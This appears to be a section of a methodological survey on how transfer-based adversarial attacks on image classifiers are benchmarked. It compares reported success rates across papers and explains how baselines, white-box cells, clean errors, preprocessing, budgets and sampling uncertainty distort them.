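PGD also helps readers connect new results with old ones, because when two papers report the same attack on the same pair of models, a reader can check whether their tests are similarly difficult. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the figures are fairly close, at 36.5% for I-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark and 40.86% for PGD in 2023. On Swin, they are 15.7% and 2.86%. Two such similar attacks are unlikely to differ fivefold, so the tests on Swin probably differ, and other attacks' Swin results are not directly comparable across the two papers.

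The link is useful even when the figures disagree, but MI-FGSM can provide it as well. For transfer from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 at 16/255, three papers report:

| Source | MI-FGSM success rate |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 27.58% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 37.4% |
| Jiang and Chen, 2026 | 51.9% |

A new attack with a 50% success rate would look impressive beside the first figure but would fall short of the baseline in the third paper. Without the MI-FGSM row, a reader could not tell whether 50% is a good result.

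### What recent papers compare with

PGD is only partly the standard baseline today. Yu and colleagues list it by name. Wang and colleagues include a row for I-FGSM but not for PGD, and in four of their six categories of attack they use MI-FGSM as the default iterative attack to which other methods are added. Papers that propose or examine individual attacks have moved further away from PGD.

| Paper | Compared with | Usual back-end |
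|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | PGD and 11 other attacks | PGD |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2025 | GI-MI, FGSRA, MuMoDIG, RAP, PGN, NCS | MI-FGSM |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and about 100 others | MI-FGSM |
| Jiang and Chen, 2026 | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| Liu and colleagues, July 2026 | DeCoWA, CWT, SIA, SID, OPS | MI-FGSM |

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with six other attacks that also change how gradients are computed or combined, while Liu and colleagues compare theirs with five that also transform the image first. Liu and colleagues mention PGD only as part of adversarial training, where it remains a standard tool.

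Two other papers from 2026 fit this pattern. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* adds momentum to every attack in its comparison. *Latent Transfer Attack*, whose method searches an image generator's internal representation for adversarial images, reports its gains over the best earlier attack for each surrogate.

The sample is small but fairly consistent. Most of these attacks still use the PGD iteration, usually with momentum added and without the random start. PGD is becoming less common as a separate row in the results.

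### A reference point and a competitor

Much of the disagreement about PGD arises because researchers use it as a baseline for two purposes. One is to measure how hard a test is. PGD works well for this because it is simple and stays the same from year to year, and it doesn't matter if every new method beats it. The other is to check whether a new attack is an improvement, for which the baseline should be the strongest comparable attack available. PGD is a poor choice for this because it transfers poorly.

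The main objection to PGD as a baseline is that it makes new methods look better than they are. AI-FGTM, a later attack that replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts its step size, fooled VGG-16 on 52.9% of images in the 2026 benchmark. That is 5.0 points less than the older MI-FGSM but 16.4 points more than I-FGSM, so it would have looked like a large advance if compared with I-FGSM alone. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks do not outperform VMI, which reached 70.8% on VGG-16, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the literature.

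The choice of competitor also matters when comparing recent attacks. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 from a ResNet-50, their attack, AFA, succeeded on 48.7% of 1,000 images. Among the six rivals, the weakest, GI-MI, reached 17.2% and the strongest, PGN, reached 47.7%. AFA therefore leads GI-MI by 31.5 points and PGN by 1.0 point, or 10 images. The comparison with PGN is the relevant one for judging whether AFA improves on earlier work.

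In the case of *Latent Transfer Attack*, a large gain survives a demanding comparison. From a ResNet-50, the new method fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images. The best earlier attack was BFA, which tries to suppress the features that matter only to the surrogate, and the new method beat it by 21.8 points. I-FGSM fooled the ViT in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues on just 7.5% of images. Against a baseline that weak, the lead would have been about 64 points, most of which earlier attacks had already gained. (Even a strong rival needs equal computation, which is why Liu and colleagues give every attack the same number of transformed images per step.)

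Omitting the reference attack also makes papers harder to compare. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare against don't overlap with those Liu and colleagues chose, and neither set includes PGD, I-FGSM or plain MI-FGSM. Both papers use a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and they share several victim models, but without a shared comparison attack, readers can't check whether the two tests are equally hard. Strong competitors also go out of date quickly, whereas a PGD result from 2023 can still be used for this check.

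The extra row would require little computation. AFA computes four gradients for each of 20 samples at every step, or 800 gradients per image over ten steps. I-FGSM needs ten per image, so running it alongside AFA would add little more than 1% to the computation needed to generate the adversarial images.

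## How are white-box cases kept out of black-box averages?

An average success rate measures transfer only if the surrogate is not among the victims. But many studies use the same models as both surrogates and victims, so their results include some white-box cases. PGD fools its surrogate almost every time, so a single white-box case can raise a low average considerably.

### The surrogate-by-victim table

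The table below follows Papernot and colleagues' layout, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. It gives the fooling rates (in %) that Yu and colleagues measured for PGD, using two of their surrogates against four of their 18 victims.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.86 | 100.00* | 2.34 | 2.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.96 | 10.20 | 100.00* | 14.02 |

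The asterisks mark the white-box cases, which would form the diagonal if the rows and columns listed the same models.

For the ResNet-50 surrogate, the average over the three black-box victims is 15.4%. Over all four models it is 36.5%, more than twice as high, although the adversarial images are the same. In general, let B be the average over the black-box victims, W the white-box success rate and n the number of models including the surrogate. The average over all n models is then

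B + (W − B)/n

The error is therefore (W − B)/n, which is large when there are few models and the attack transfers poorly. In a pool of ten models with W = 100%, including the white-box case raises the average by 1 point for an attack with B = 90% and by 9 points for one with B = 10%. Including the surrogate thus tends to shrink the differences between attacks, and it inflates the averages of weak attacks such as PGD the most.

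### How studies mark or remove the white-box case

Yu and colleagues leave the white-box rate in the table and mark it with an asterisk. Readers can then see whether the attack worked on its own surrogate, but they can't tell from the asterisk whether an average includes that rate.

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues put a dash in place of the surrogate's result and average over the other nine models. For example, when they used a ResNet-50 surrogate with SGM, a method that gives more weight to the gradient through the skip connections, the nine victims' accuracies added up to 287.72%, which divided by nine gives the reported average of 31.97%.

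The dash makes a large difference for weak attacks such as I-FGSM. Had its TA-Bench average of 8.42% included the surrogates, and had it fooled each of them on every image, the figure would have been

8.42 + (100 − 8.42)/10 = 17.58%

Jiang and Chen prevent the problem earlier, with scripts that stop if the surrogate is also one of the victims. They note that this overlap is easy to create on CIFAR-10 because the defended models in RobustBench, a public collection, are natural choices for both roles. Their rule applies within each experiment, so a model can still be a surrogate in one and a victim in another.

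Liu and colleagues use asterisks and also state that they exclude white-box results from black-box averages. They also report the best black-box result for each victim across five surrogates. Without the exclusion, the best result would often be the white-box one. On ViT-B/16, for example, the highest rate in their table is 99.7%, from an attack computed on ViT-B/16 itself, while the best black-box rate is 72.9%, from a ResNet-101.

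The stated justification for this measure is that a real attacker may have several surrogates to choose from. But an attacker who can't query the victim doesn't know which surrogate will work best, so the score is closer to an upper limit than to what the attacker should expect.

Excluding white-box cases also affects victims unequally. ViT-B/16 is the only transformer among the five surrogates, so black-box attacks on it must use a CNN surrogate. Attacks on CaiT, another transformer, can use the ViT surrogate and reach 92.8%, compared with 80.8% from the best CNN. Part of ViT-B/16's apparent resistance may therefore come from the lack of a second transformer surrogate.

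Even a paper with a clear rule for excluding white-box cases can report an average that may include one. Liu and colleagues tested different settings of their attack with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and averaged the results over "six CNNs", but the six CNNs on their list of victims include that ResNet-18. This probably did little harm, because the attack fools its surrogate almost every time whatever the settings. The white-box case would raise all the averages by similar amounts and make the differences between settings look slightly smaller.

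### What one white-box cell does to a ranking

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Their table of gradient-based attacks has a column headed "Average", which covers all 13 models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate. The averages without it follow from the individual results:

| Attack (average success rate in %) | All 13 models, as printed | 12 black-box victims | 7 undefended black-box victims |
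|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| FGSM's lead over I-FGSM | 2.6 | 7.0 | 8.9 |

FGSM's rates on the twelve black-box victims add up to 344.2, an average of 28.7. I-FGSM's add up to 259.9, an average of 21.7. The printed average also includes the surrogate, where I-FGSM leads by 50.4 points. Spread over thirteen models, that lead contributes 3.9 points in I-FGSM's favor and offsets more than half of FGSM's lead in transfer.

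The further increase from 7.0 to 8.9 points comes instead from leaving out the five defended models, on which FGSM leads by only 4.3 points. These models are black-box cases, and whether to include them depends on what the average is meant to describe.

Including the white-box cell also changes the order of some attacks. I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, two variants of I-FGSM, rank above FGSM in the printed averages but below it on the black-box victims. I-FGS²M takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. VA-I-FGSM takes larger steps throughout and also uses gradients for other labels.

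| Attack (average success rate in %) | On the surrogate | All 13 models, as printed | 12 black-box victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGS²M | 99.8 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

On average, both variants transfer worse than the one-step attack they were meant to improve on, although the printed column makes them appear to transfer better.

Including white-box cases in an average can understate a new attack's improvement over the baseline. MEF, which searches for flat maxima of the loss, has the highest average in the same table. Excluding the surrogate lowers MEF's average only from 77.5% to 75.7% but lowers that of the baseline, I-FGSM, by 6 points, so MEF's lead grows from about 50 to 54 points.

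### Three ways to summarise 18 victims

Yu and colleagues propose three summary measures, called protocols, to replace separate results for 18 models. Protocol 1 combines the models by averaging their outputs and measures how often the combined model gives a wrong label. Protocol 2 is the number of models each image fools, averaged over all images. Protocol 3 is the share of images that fool all 18.

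With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report:

| Attack | Protocol 1: combined model fooled (%) | Protocol 2: models fooled, out of 18 | Protocol 3: all 18 fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.68 | 4.22 | 0.10 |
| MI-FGSM | 8.60 | 6.51 | 0.38 |
| DI | 14.24 | 7.01 | 0.68 |
| LinBP | 13.44 | 8.29 | 0.52 |
| SGM | 21.62 | 7.74 | 1.22 |

The best attack can depend on the measure. LinBP, which skips the network's nonlinear layers when it computes the gradient, fools the most models per image. SGM does better on the combined model and produces more than twice as many images that fool all 18. An attack can get a high average count by reliably fooling the easy victims, but protocol 3 depends on the hardest ones.

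The surrogate is one of the 18 models, so the count in protocol 2 may include a white-box case. The individual fooling rates can be used to check this, because the average count per image equals the sum of the counted models' rates, written as fractions. For example, if 40% of images fool one model and 10% fool another, an image fools 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 models on average.

| Surrogate and attack | Sum without the surrogate | Sum with the surrogate | Reported count |
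|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 3.32 | 4.32 | 4.22 |
| ResNet-50, DI | 6.08 | 7.08 | 7.01 |
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 4.25 | 5.25 | 5.11 |

The reported counts are much closer to the sums that include the surrogate, so protocol 2 appears to count it. The small remaining gaps may come from the three dynamic networks. Some of their fooling rates don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 5,000, which suggests those rates are based on a different set of images.

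PGD and DI both fool the ResNet-50 on every image, so subtracting 1 from each attack's count removes the white-box case. PGD then fools 3.22 of the 17 black-box models, and DI fools 6.01. DI's lead is still 2.79 models, but as a share of PGD's count it rises from 66% to 87%. Equal white-box rates therefore cancel out in the difference between two counts but distort their ratio.

The surrogate matters less in the other two protocols. It cannot raise the result of protocol 3, because requiring an image to fool one more model can only make the test harder. In protocol 1, its influence depends on whether the combined model averages logits or probabilities. Yu and colleagues mention logits in their introduction but define the protocol with probabilities. With probabilities, the surrogate can add at most 1/18, or about 0.06, to the average for a wrong label. Logits have no such limit, so a surrogate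 with very large logits could outweigh many other models.

### Averaging over victims or over surrogates

The averages discussed so far keep the surrogate fixed and cover many victims, which shows how much an attacker can achieve with one particular model. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the victim fixed and averages over surrogates, which shows how vulnerable one victim is to attackers who hold different models.

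They computed images on four transformers and tested them on eight, including the same four. They excluded white-box cases from the averages, so the average for ViT-B/16, which was itself a surrogate, covered the other three surrogates, while the average for DeiT-B covered all four. I-FGSM, which they call BIM, averaged 20.77% on ViT-B/16 and 33.53% on DeiT-B. Part of this gap could come from the different sets of surrogates, because only the DeiT-B average includes images made on ViT-B/16.

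The order of averaging also affects the overall result, because some victims have fewer black-box surrogates than others. Wei and colleagues report 58.67% for their attack, which ignores the gradient through the attention weights and changes only a random selection of patches at each step. This figure is the mean of the eight victims' averages. ViT-B/16's average includes three results and DeiT-B's includes four, so each ViT-B/16 result has more weight in the overall figure. Each surrogate has seven black-box victims, so averaging over victims first would weight all 28 results equally and give about 59.3%. The difference is small here, but it could be larger if the success rates varied more.

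This problem does not arise in TA-Bench, where the same ten models serve as surrogates and victims. Every row and column has nine black-box cells, so averaging over rows first or columns first gives the same result. Li and colleagues also report the best and worst surrogate for each attack. I-FGSM has an overall success rate of 8.42%, but the rate ranges from 4.54% with an EfficientNetV2-M surrogate to 12.21% with a ResNet-50.

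Even in a square table, however, leaving out the diagonal can distort comparisons between surrogates, because each surrogate is then tested on a slightly different set of victims. When Li and colleagues combined SGM with their strongest optimisation back-end, the victims' average accuracy was 31.97% on images from ResNet-50 and 28.80% on images from ViT-B, a 3.2-point advantage for ViT-B as a surrogate. Much of this gap arises because the ResNet-50 average includes ViT-B, the most resistant of its nine victims, while the ViT-B average excludes it. On the eight victims common to both surrogates, the averages are 29.9% and 28.6%, and ViT-B's advantage shrinks to 1.3 points.

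### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also compute each adversarial image using several surrogates at once, for instance by averaging their gradients. All of these surrogates are then white-box cases, and the black-box average should exclude them. This makes runs with different numbers of surrogates harder to compare, because adding a surrogate can remove a victim model from the average.

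Suppose someone adds ViT as a second surrogate to the I-FGSM attack of Wang and colleagues, and this doesn't help against any other model. With the original surrogate, the attack's average success rate over the seven undefended victims was 19.6%. ViT was the hardest of these, fooled on only 7.5% of images. Now that it is a surrogate, it is left out, and the average over the other six is 21.6%. The attack would seem to have improved by 2 points, though it does no better against any of those six. A fair comparison uses only the six victims that are black-box in both runs.

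*MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty in a study of deepfake detectors, which classify face images as real or fake. The first run used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, and the second added a vision transformer, ViT-P. ViT-P was not a victim in the first run, so adding it as a surrogate left the same two black-box victims in both. The black-box averages are therefore comparable, but the white-box averages are not, because only the second includes ViT-P.

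Adding ViT-P as a surrogate raised PGD's success rate on both original surrogates, from 56.45% to 57.02% on the ResNet-50 and from 60.37% to 63.64% on the DenseNet-121. But the white-box average fell from about 58% to 48.80%, because it now included ViT-P, which PGD fooled on only 25.74% of images. The black-box average rose slightly, to 4.87%.

The study also uses a competition's official score, which adds up the adversarial images that fool each of four detectors, two white-box and two black-box, and weights each image by its similarity to the original. With two surrogates, the method of Seo and colleagues fooled the white-box detectors on 99.96% of images and the black-box detectors on 7.16%, so roughly 93% of its score came from white-box cases. With ViT-P added, MI-FGSM transferred better than their method (7.59% against 5.60%) but scored lower (2,480 against 2,709). The score is reasonable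 for a competition that rewards both abilities, but it is a poor measure of transfer.

### Victims that resemble the surrogate

A victim can have different weights from the surrogate but the same architecture or similar training. This is still a black-box case, but one might expect such models to be so easy to fool that they inflate the average almost as much as the surrogate itself.

The evidence that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures is mixed. When Yu and colleagues ran PGD on ViT-B/16, it fooled the smaller ViT-S/16 on 57.58% of images but Swin on only 14.02%. DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, was in between at 29.54%. Wei and colleagues explain that ViT relies on pretraining with a very large image collection and that DeiT's developers wanted to avoid this. Similar training may therefore matter more than an identical architecture, although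 there are too few models here to separate the two effects.

Other closely related models were not easy to fool. In the same study, PGD images from a ResNet-50 fooled a dynamic network built on a ResNet-50 only 7.65% of the time, but fooled DenseNet-121, a separate architecture that also has skip connections, 49.04% of the time. In the deepfake study, ViT-P has the same architecture as one of the black-box victims, but adding it as a surrogate lowered that victim's error rate under three of the four attacks. Seo and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour matters more for transfer than similar structure. ViT-P recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes, while the victim recognised nearly all of them.

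Li and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate for seven generation-based attacks and kept the closely related ResNet-50 among the ten victims. All seven attacks fooled VGG-19 more often than the ResNet-50, so a rule against victims from the surrogate's family would have removed the ResNet-50 and kept a victim that was easier to fool.

It therefore seems best to treat models related to the surrogate as black-box cases but report them separately. Jiang and Chen do roughly this on ImageNet. Their main comparisons use surrogates and victims from different families, and a separate control uses two ResNet-50s.

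Information about a victim can also enter an attack through its settings. Li and colleagues tuned many of the attacks in TA-Bench on the ten main models, using 500 images that they left out of the final test. The same models later served as victims, although the adversarial images were computed without them. Li and colleagues also tested the attacks on 15 models that had played no part in the tuning, and most of their conclusions held. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of their attack by its average success on six CNNs and five transformers, apparently the same models as in their main comparison, and report no such check. Such leakage is more likely to favour the newer attacks, which have more settings to tune than PGD.

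## Why do papers report different figures for the same transfer?

Two papers from 2026 tested what looks like the same attack. Wang and colleagues and Jiang and Chen both ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and both reported the share of all images that the victim then misclassified. Their results are far apart:

| Victim (success rate in %) | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and Chen | Difference |
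|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5 | 34.9 | 20.4 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 40.9 | 12.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 51.9 | 14.5 |

Each rate comes from 1,000 images, so its margin of error is two or three points. Random sampling of images can't explain gaps this large, so the two set-ups must differ.

### What the two papers did differently

| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1.6/255 | 2/255 |
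| Images | a ready-made "ImageNet-compatible" set | a sample of the ImageNet validation set |
| Image size | 299 × 299, resized to 224 × 224 | 224 × 224, but 299 × 299 for Inception-v3 |
| Transformer victims | "ViT" and "Swin", no size given | ViT-B/16 and Swin-B |
| Attack code | TransferAttack, their own library | torchattacks, another public library |

All of these differences are documented, but their effects are harder to establish. Jiang and Chen's larger steps raise the ratio of total step length to budget from 1 to 1.25, which should help their attack a little but is unlikely to account for 20 points.

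The victim networks may also differ between papers. Swin comes in several sizes, and different sets of trained weights are available under the name ResNet-50. Different weights could change both the surrogate's gradients and the victim's resistance to the attack. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

The choice of images turns out to be easier to examine, because it affects how many of them the victim would have misclassified anyway.

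### Four ways to count the same attack

Papers differ in which images they count in the denominator of the success rate. Jiang and Chen distinguish three options: all images, the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, and the images that both surrogate and victim classified correctly. Yu and colleagues use a fourth for their fooling rate, the images that fooled the surrogate, out of a set that all their surrogates had classified correctly.

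An invented example shows how far apart the four can be. Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 images, which fall into four groups according to how the two models classified the unaltered pictures:

| Correct before the attack | Images | Victim wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 700 | 140 |
| Victim only | 100 | 40 |
| Surrogate only | 50 | 50 |
| Neither model | 150 | 150 |

The victim misclassified the last two groups from the start and still does. Suppose also that the attack fools the surrogate on 600 of the 700 images in the first group, and that 138 of these also fool the victim. For simplicity, let the fooling rate of Yu and colleagues start from that first group, as it would if the victim were also one of their surrogates. The same attack then has four success rates:

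| Images in the denominator | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 380 / 1,000 | 38.0% |
| Victim correct before the attack | 180 / 800 | 22.5% |
| Both models correct before the attack | 140 / 700 | 20.0% |
| Both correct, and the surrogate fooled (Q/P) | 138 / 600 | 23.0% |

Most of the drop from 38.0% to 22.5% comes from removing the 200 images that the victim misclassified even before the attack. The rate drops further to 20.0% because the images that only the victim classified correctly were easier to attack. I constructed the example that way, but it is plausible in practice, because an image that one model already misclassifies is probably ambiguous, and a small change may be enough to make the other model misclassify it too.

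The fooling rate is higher than the third figure because it excludes the 100 images for which the attack failed on the surrogate, only two of which fooled the victim.

Li and colleagues go further than these options and keep only images that every victim classifies correctly. This removes clean errors, the mistakes a model makes on unaltered images, and evaluates all the victims on the same images. It probably also makes the attack harder, since images that ten or more networks all classify correctly are likely to be clear ones.

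### How clean errors raise the success rate

Let c be the victim's clean error rate and a the attack's success rate on images the victim originally got right. If the images it got wrong stay wrong, the success rate over all images is

c + (1 − c) · a

Even an attack that does nothing (a = 0) therefore has a success rate of c. Jiang and Chen calculated the success rate of the same attack both ways. MI-FGSM from the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 44.0% over four victims when they counted all images, and 31.2% when they counted only those the victim had classified correctly.

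Clean errors also shrink the differences between attacks, because a better attack can't raise its success rate on images that the victim already misclassifies. Adding input diversity at every step raised the first average by 14.6 points and the second by 18.0.

The victims' own clean errors make it possible to apply the formula to each of them. In a separate measurement of gradients, Jiang and Chen started with 500 ImageNet images and kept those that each model classified correctly. ViT-B/16 kept 404, which means a clean error of 19.2%. For this victim the formula gives

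a = (34.9 − 19.2) / (100 − 19.2) = 19.4%

The same calculation for the other two victims brings the results much closer to those of Wang and colleagues:

| Victim (in %) | Clean error | Success over all images | Estimated success on images it got right | Wang and colleagues, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 19.2 | 34.9 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| Swin-B | 18.2 | 40.9 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 24.0 | 51.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |

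The estimates are based on clean errors from a different sample of images, but they seem reasonably accurate. For ConvNeXt-B, the fourth victim, they average 30.7%, close to the 31.2% that Jiang and Chen measured directly.

If Wang and colleagues' victim models made almost no clean errors, clean errors alone would explain the gaps on Swin and Inception-v3 and about three quarters of the gap on ViT. Their success rates set a rough upper limit on those errors. Under I-FGSM, their ViT misclassified only 7.5% of images, so its clean error rate was at most 7.5% unless the attack corrected some of its mistakes. That is less than half the 19.2% clean error rate of the other paper's ViT-B/16. The ready-made image set is therefore probably easier to classify, although better weights could also have contributed.

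The limits for Swin and Inception-v3 are looser, at 15.7% and 17.7%. If all three victims had clean errors at their limits, gaps of 12 to 13 points would remain after correcting both papers. This is unlikely, because I-FGSM would then have fooled none of the images that the victims classified correctly. Clean errors therefore probably explain a good part of the discrepancy, but the exact share can't be calculated from the success rates alone.

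A third set of results shows that denominators can't explain all the differences between papers. With MI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 at the same budget, Yu and colleagues report fooling rates of 6.16% on ViT-B/16 and 5.52% on Swin-B. Their image selection removes many clean errors and favours clear pictures, but 5.52% is so far below the 27.8% estimated for Jiang and Chen's Swin-B that other settings very likely differ too.

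### A victim that hardly reacts to the attack

Clean errors matter most for adversarially trained victim models, which are harder to attack but usually less accurate on ordinary images. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the success rates against the adversarially trained model are 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM. On VGG-16, the same three attacks differ by up to 21 points.

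The three success rates of about 40% don't show how many errors the attacks caused, because that also depends on the model's clean error. The model may misclassify about 40% of the images without an attack, in which case the attacks add almost nothing. This is plausible because nine other adversarially trained models misclassified between 24% and 42% of the 500 images in Jiang and Chen's measurement without an attack. But if the model's clean error were 24%, each of the three attacks would have fooled it on roughly 16% of all images.

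Suppose the clean error were 39.0%, or 390 of the 1,000 images. I-FGSM would then have added 7 errors, FGSM 10 and MI-FGSM 16, making MI-FGSM more than twice as effective as I-FGSM even though their reported success rates differ by only 0.9 points. A row for the unaltered images would show which reading is right, and it requires one extra pass through each victim model.

Not every attack in the column stays at 40%. GRA, which combines gradients from several points near the current image, reaches 49.7%. An attack can therefore make the model misclassify some images it would otherwise get right, whatever its clean error.

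### Software and preprocessing

Jiang and Chen also ran MI-FGSM with TransferAttack, the library that Wang and colleagues maintain. Attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin-B succeeded 23.9% of the time with TransferAttack and 40.9% with torchattacks. From an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the rates were 42.2% and 68.6%. Jiang and Chen attribute the differences to the libraries' default number of steps, step size and preprocessing, and warn readers to compare only results from the same table.

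The 17.0-point drop on Swin-B is larger than the whole gap between the two papers on Swin. It also casts some doubt on their close agreement after correcting for clean errors. With a clean error of 18.2%, the 23.9% would correspond to a success rate of only 7.0% on images that Swin-B classified correctly. If the same library produced 28.1% for Wang and colleagues on images with few clean errors, their Swin must have been easier to fool or some other setting must have helped the attack. Several differences may therefore have cancelled out. Jiang and Chen changed more than one setting when they changed the library, so their comparison can't identify which one caused the drop.

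Preprocessing is the one suspect for which there is a separate test. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop a picture before classifying it. For a ResNet-50 victim, Li and colleagues enlarge the adversarial image to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 × 224 and classify that. Resizing blends neighbouring pixel values, which can blur a finely tuned perturbation. The crop then discards

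1 − (224/256)² = 23.4%

of the picture's area, along with whatever changes the attacker made there. Many earlier studies skipped these operations and fed the adversarial image straight to the victim, or only resized it to the victim's input size.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the victims' usual preprocessing using one set of I-FGSM images, generated on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. The researchers saw similar drops with other surrogates and attacks.

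A loss of 1.6 points is small beside a 20-point gap, but it is about 12% of a low success rate. That loss also comes from one kind of preprocessing. Enlarging a finished adversarial image from 224 to 299 pixels for Inception-v3 is a different kind, and its effect on the comparison between the two 2026 papers is unknown.

### The effect of the budget

A larger budget lets every pixel value move further, so success rates generally rise with it. There is no fixed rate of conversion between budgets, however. Jiang and Chen repeated their experiment at 4/255, a quarter of their usual budget:

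| Surrogate and attack (average success rate in %) | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MI-FGSM | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary, with input diversity | 47.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained, MI-FGSM | 34.9 | 76.0 |
| Adversarially trained, with input diversity | 32.0 | 65.7 |

With a quarter of the budget, the success rate of MI-FGSM on the ordinary surrogate roughly halved on images the victims classified correctly, from 31% to about 16%, if both averages cover the same four victims, whose mean clean error was about 19%. The overall success rate fell by only about a quarter because it also counts clean errors, which make up much of what remains.

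The budget also changes which attack looks best. At 16/255, the strongest entry is MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained surrogate, while at 4/255 it is input diversity on the ordinary one. Yu and colleagues likewise found that an attack that transfers better at one budget doesn't necessarily transfer better at another. A ranking from TA-Bench, where Li and colleagues chose 8/255 to keep the changes almost invisible, may therefore not hold in papers that use 16/255.

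### Uncertainty over seeds, images and victims

Many papers print a success rate with a small "±" behind it. What the number means depends on what the researchers varied.

Researchers often repeat the attack with different random seeds to measure the variation caused by its own random choices, such as the starting point of PGD or the resizing in input diversity. MI-FGSM starts at the clean image and makes no random choices, so every run gives the same result, and Jiang and Chen report a spread of zero. With input diversity on the ordinary surrogate, the spread over five seeds was 0.5 points. These spreads don't measure how the attack would perform on other photographs.

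For that, the number of images matters. If an attack succeeds on a share p of N images drawn at random, the standard error of the rate is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

With p = 34.9% and N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the 95% margin is about ±3.0 points. The margin is ±2.2 points for the 14.5% that Wang and colleagues report on ViT. The two rates therefore differ by 20.4 ± 3.7 points.

Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 450 of 1,000 images and attack B on 420. If each attack used a separate set of images, A's lead of 3 points would have a margin of ±4.3 points and could easily be chance. If both used the same set, and only A fooled the victim on 40 images and only B on 10, the margin would be about ±1.4 points and A's lead would be fairly secure. The two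 percentages are the same in both cases, so a paper needs to include the outcome for each image.

Jiang and Chen used a bootstrap to examine how input diversity affects the adversarially trained surrogate. A bootstrap resamples the images many times, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result each time. Among images that the victim classified correctly, input diversity lowered the success rate by 6.1 points on Inception-v3 (95% interval 4.2 to 8.1) and by 19.0 points on ConvNeXt-B (16.4 to 21.6).

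These intervals don't overlap, so the loss depends on the victim. A claim about victims in general has to account for this variation, so Jiang and Chen resampled the four victims instead of the images. The average change was −12.1 points, and the interval widened to between −16.9 and −7.2. With the ordinary surrogate, results were much more similar across the four victims, and the interval ran only from +16.7 to +19.1. Four victims are a small sample, and researchers don't choose them at random, so even the wider interval may understate the uncertainty.

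Each attack added to a comparison provides less independent evidence than a separate test would. Jiang and Chen added input diversity to ten attacks and tested them all on the same images. The results were so correlated that they were equivalent to only four or five independent tests. A component that helps nine of ten attacks on one surrogate and one victim has therefore passed far fewer than nine independent tests.

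## How do ResNet, VGG, ViT and Swin victims change the reported success?

The choice of victim can change PGD's reported success rate about twentyfold. Yu and colleagues computed 5,000 adversarial images on a ResNet-50, and these images fooled DenseNet-121 49.0% of the time and ViT-B/16 2.3% of the time. An average over several victims therefore depends heavily on which models it includes.

### PGD results by victim

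The fooling rates below are for PGD with a budget of 16/255. T, S, B and L stand for the tiny, small, base and large versions of a transformer.

| Victim (fooling rate in %) | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0 | 11.4 |
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 10.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| DeiT-T | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| ViT-S | 3.8 | 57.6 |
| DeiT-S | 3.2 | 27.6 |
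| Swin-B | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| DeiT-B | 2.4 | 29.5 |
| ViT-B | 2.3 | – |
| ViT-L | 1.0 | 36.4 |
| **Average of the CNNs** | 34.0 | 11.6 |
| **Average of the transformers** | 3.4 | 31.8 |

Yu and colleagues kept only images that all seven surrogates (the four CNNs, ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B) classified correctly, so most of these rates include no clean errors. They did not filter on ViT-S, ViT-L, DeiT-T or DeiT-S, so some of the images counted as successes against these models may have been misclassified before the attack. Such errors could explain part of the 8.2% for DeiT-T, the smallest of the transformers.

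The results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that larger transformers are harder to fool. The ResNet-50 column is consistent with it, but in the ViT-B column the attack success rate rises with size across the three DeiT models, from 25.6% to 29.5%.

In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 produced a similar order but smaller differences:

| Victim | Type | Success rate (%) |
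|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | CNN, built for phones | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 17.7 |
| Swin | transformer | 15.7 |
| Visformer | transformer with some convolutional layers | 14.4 |
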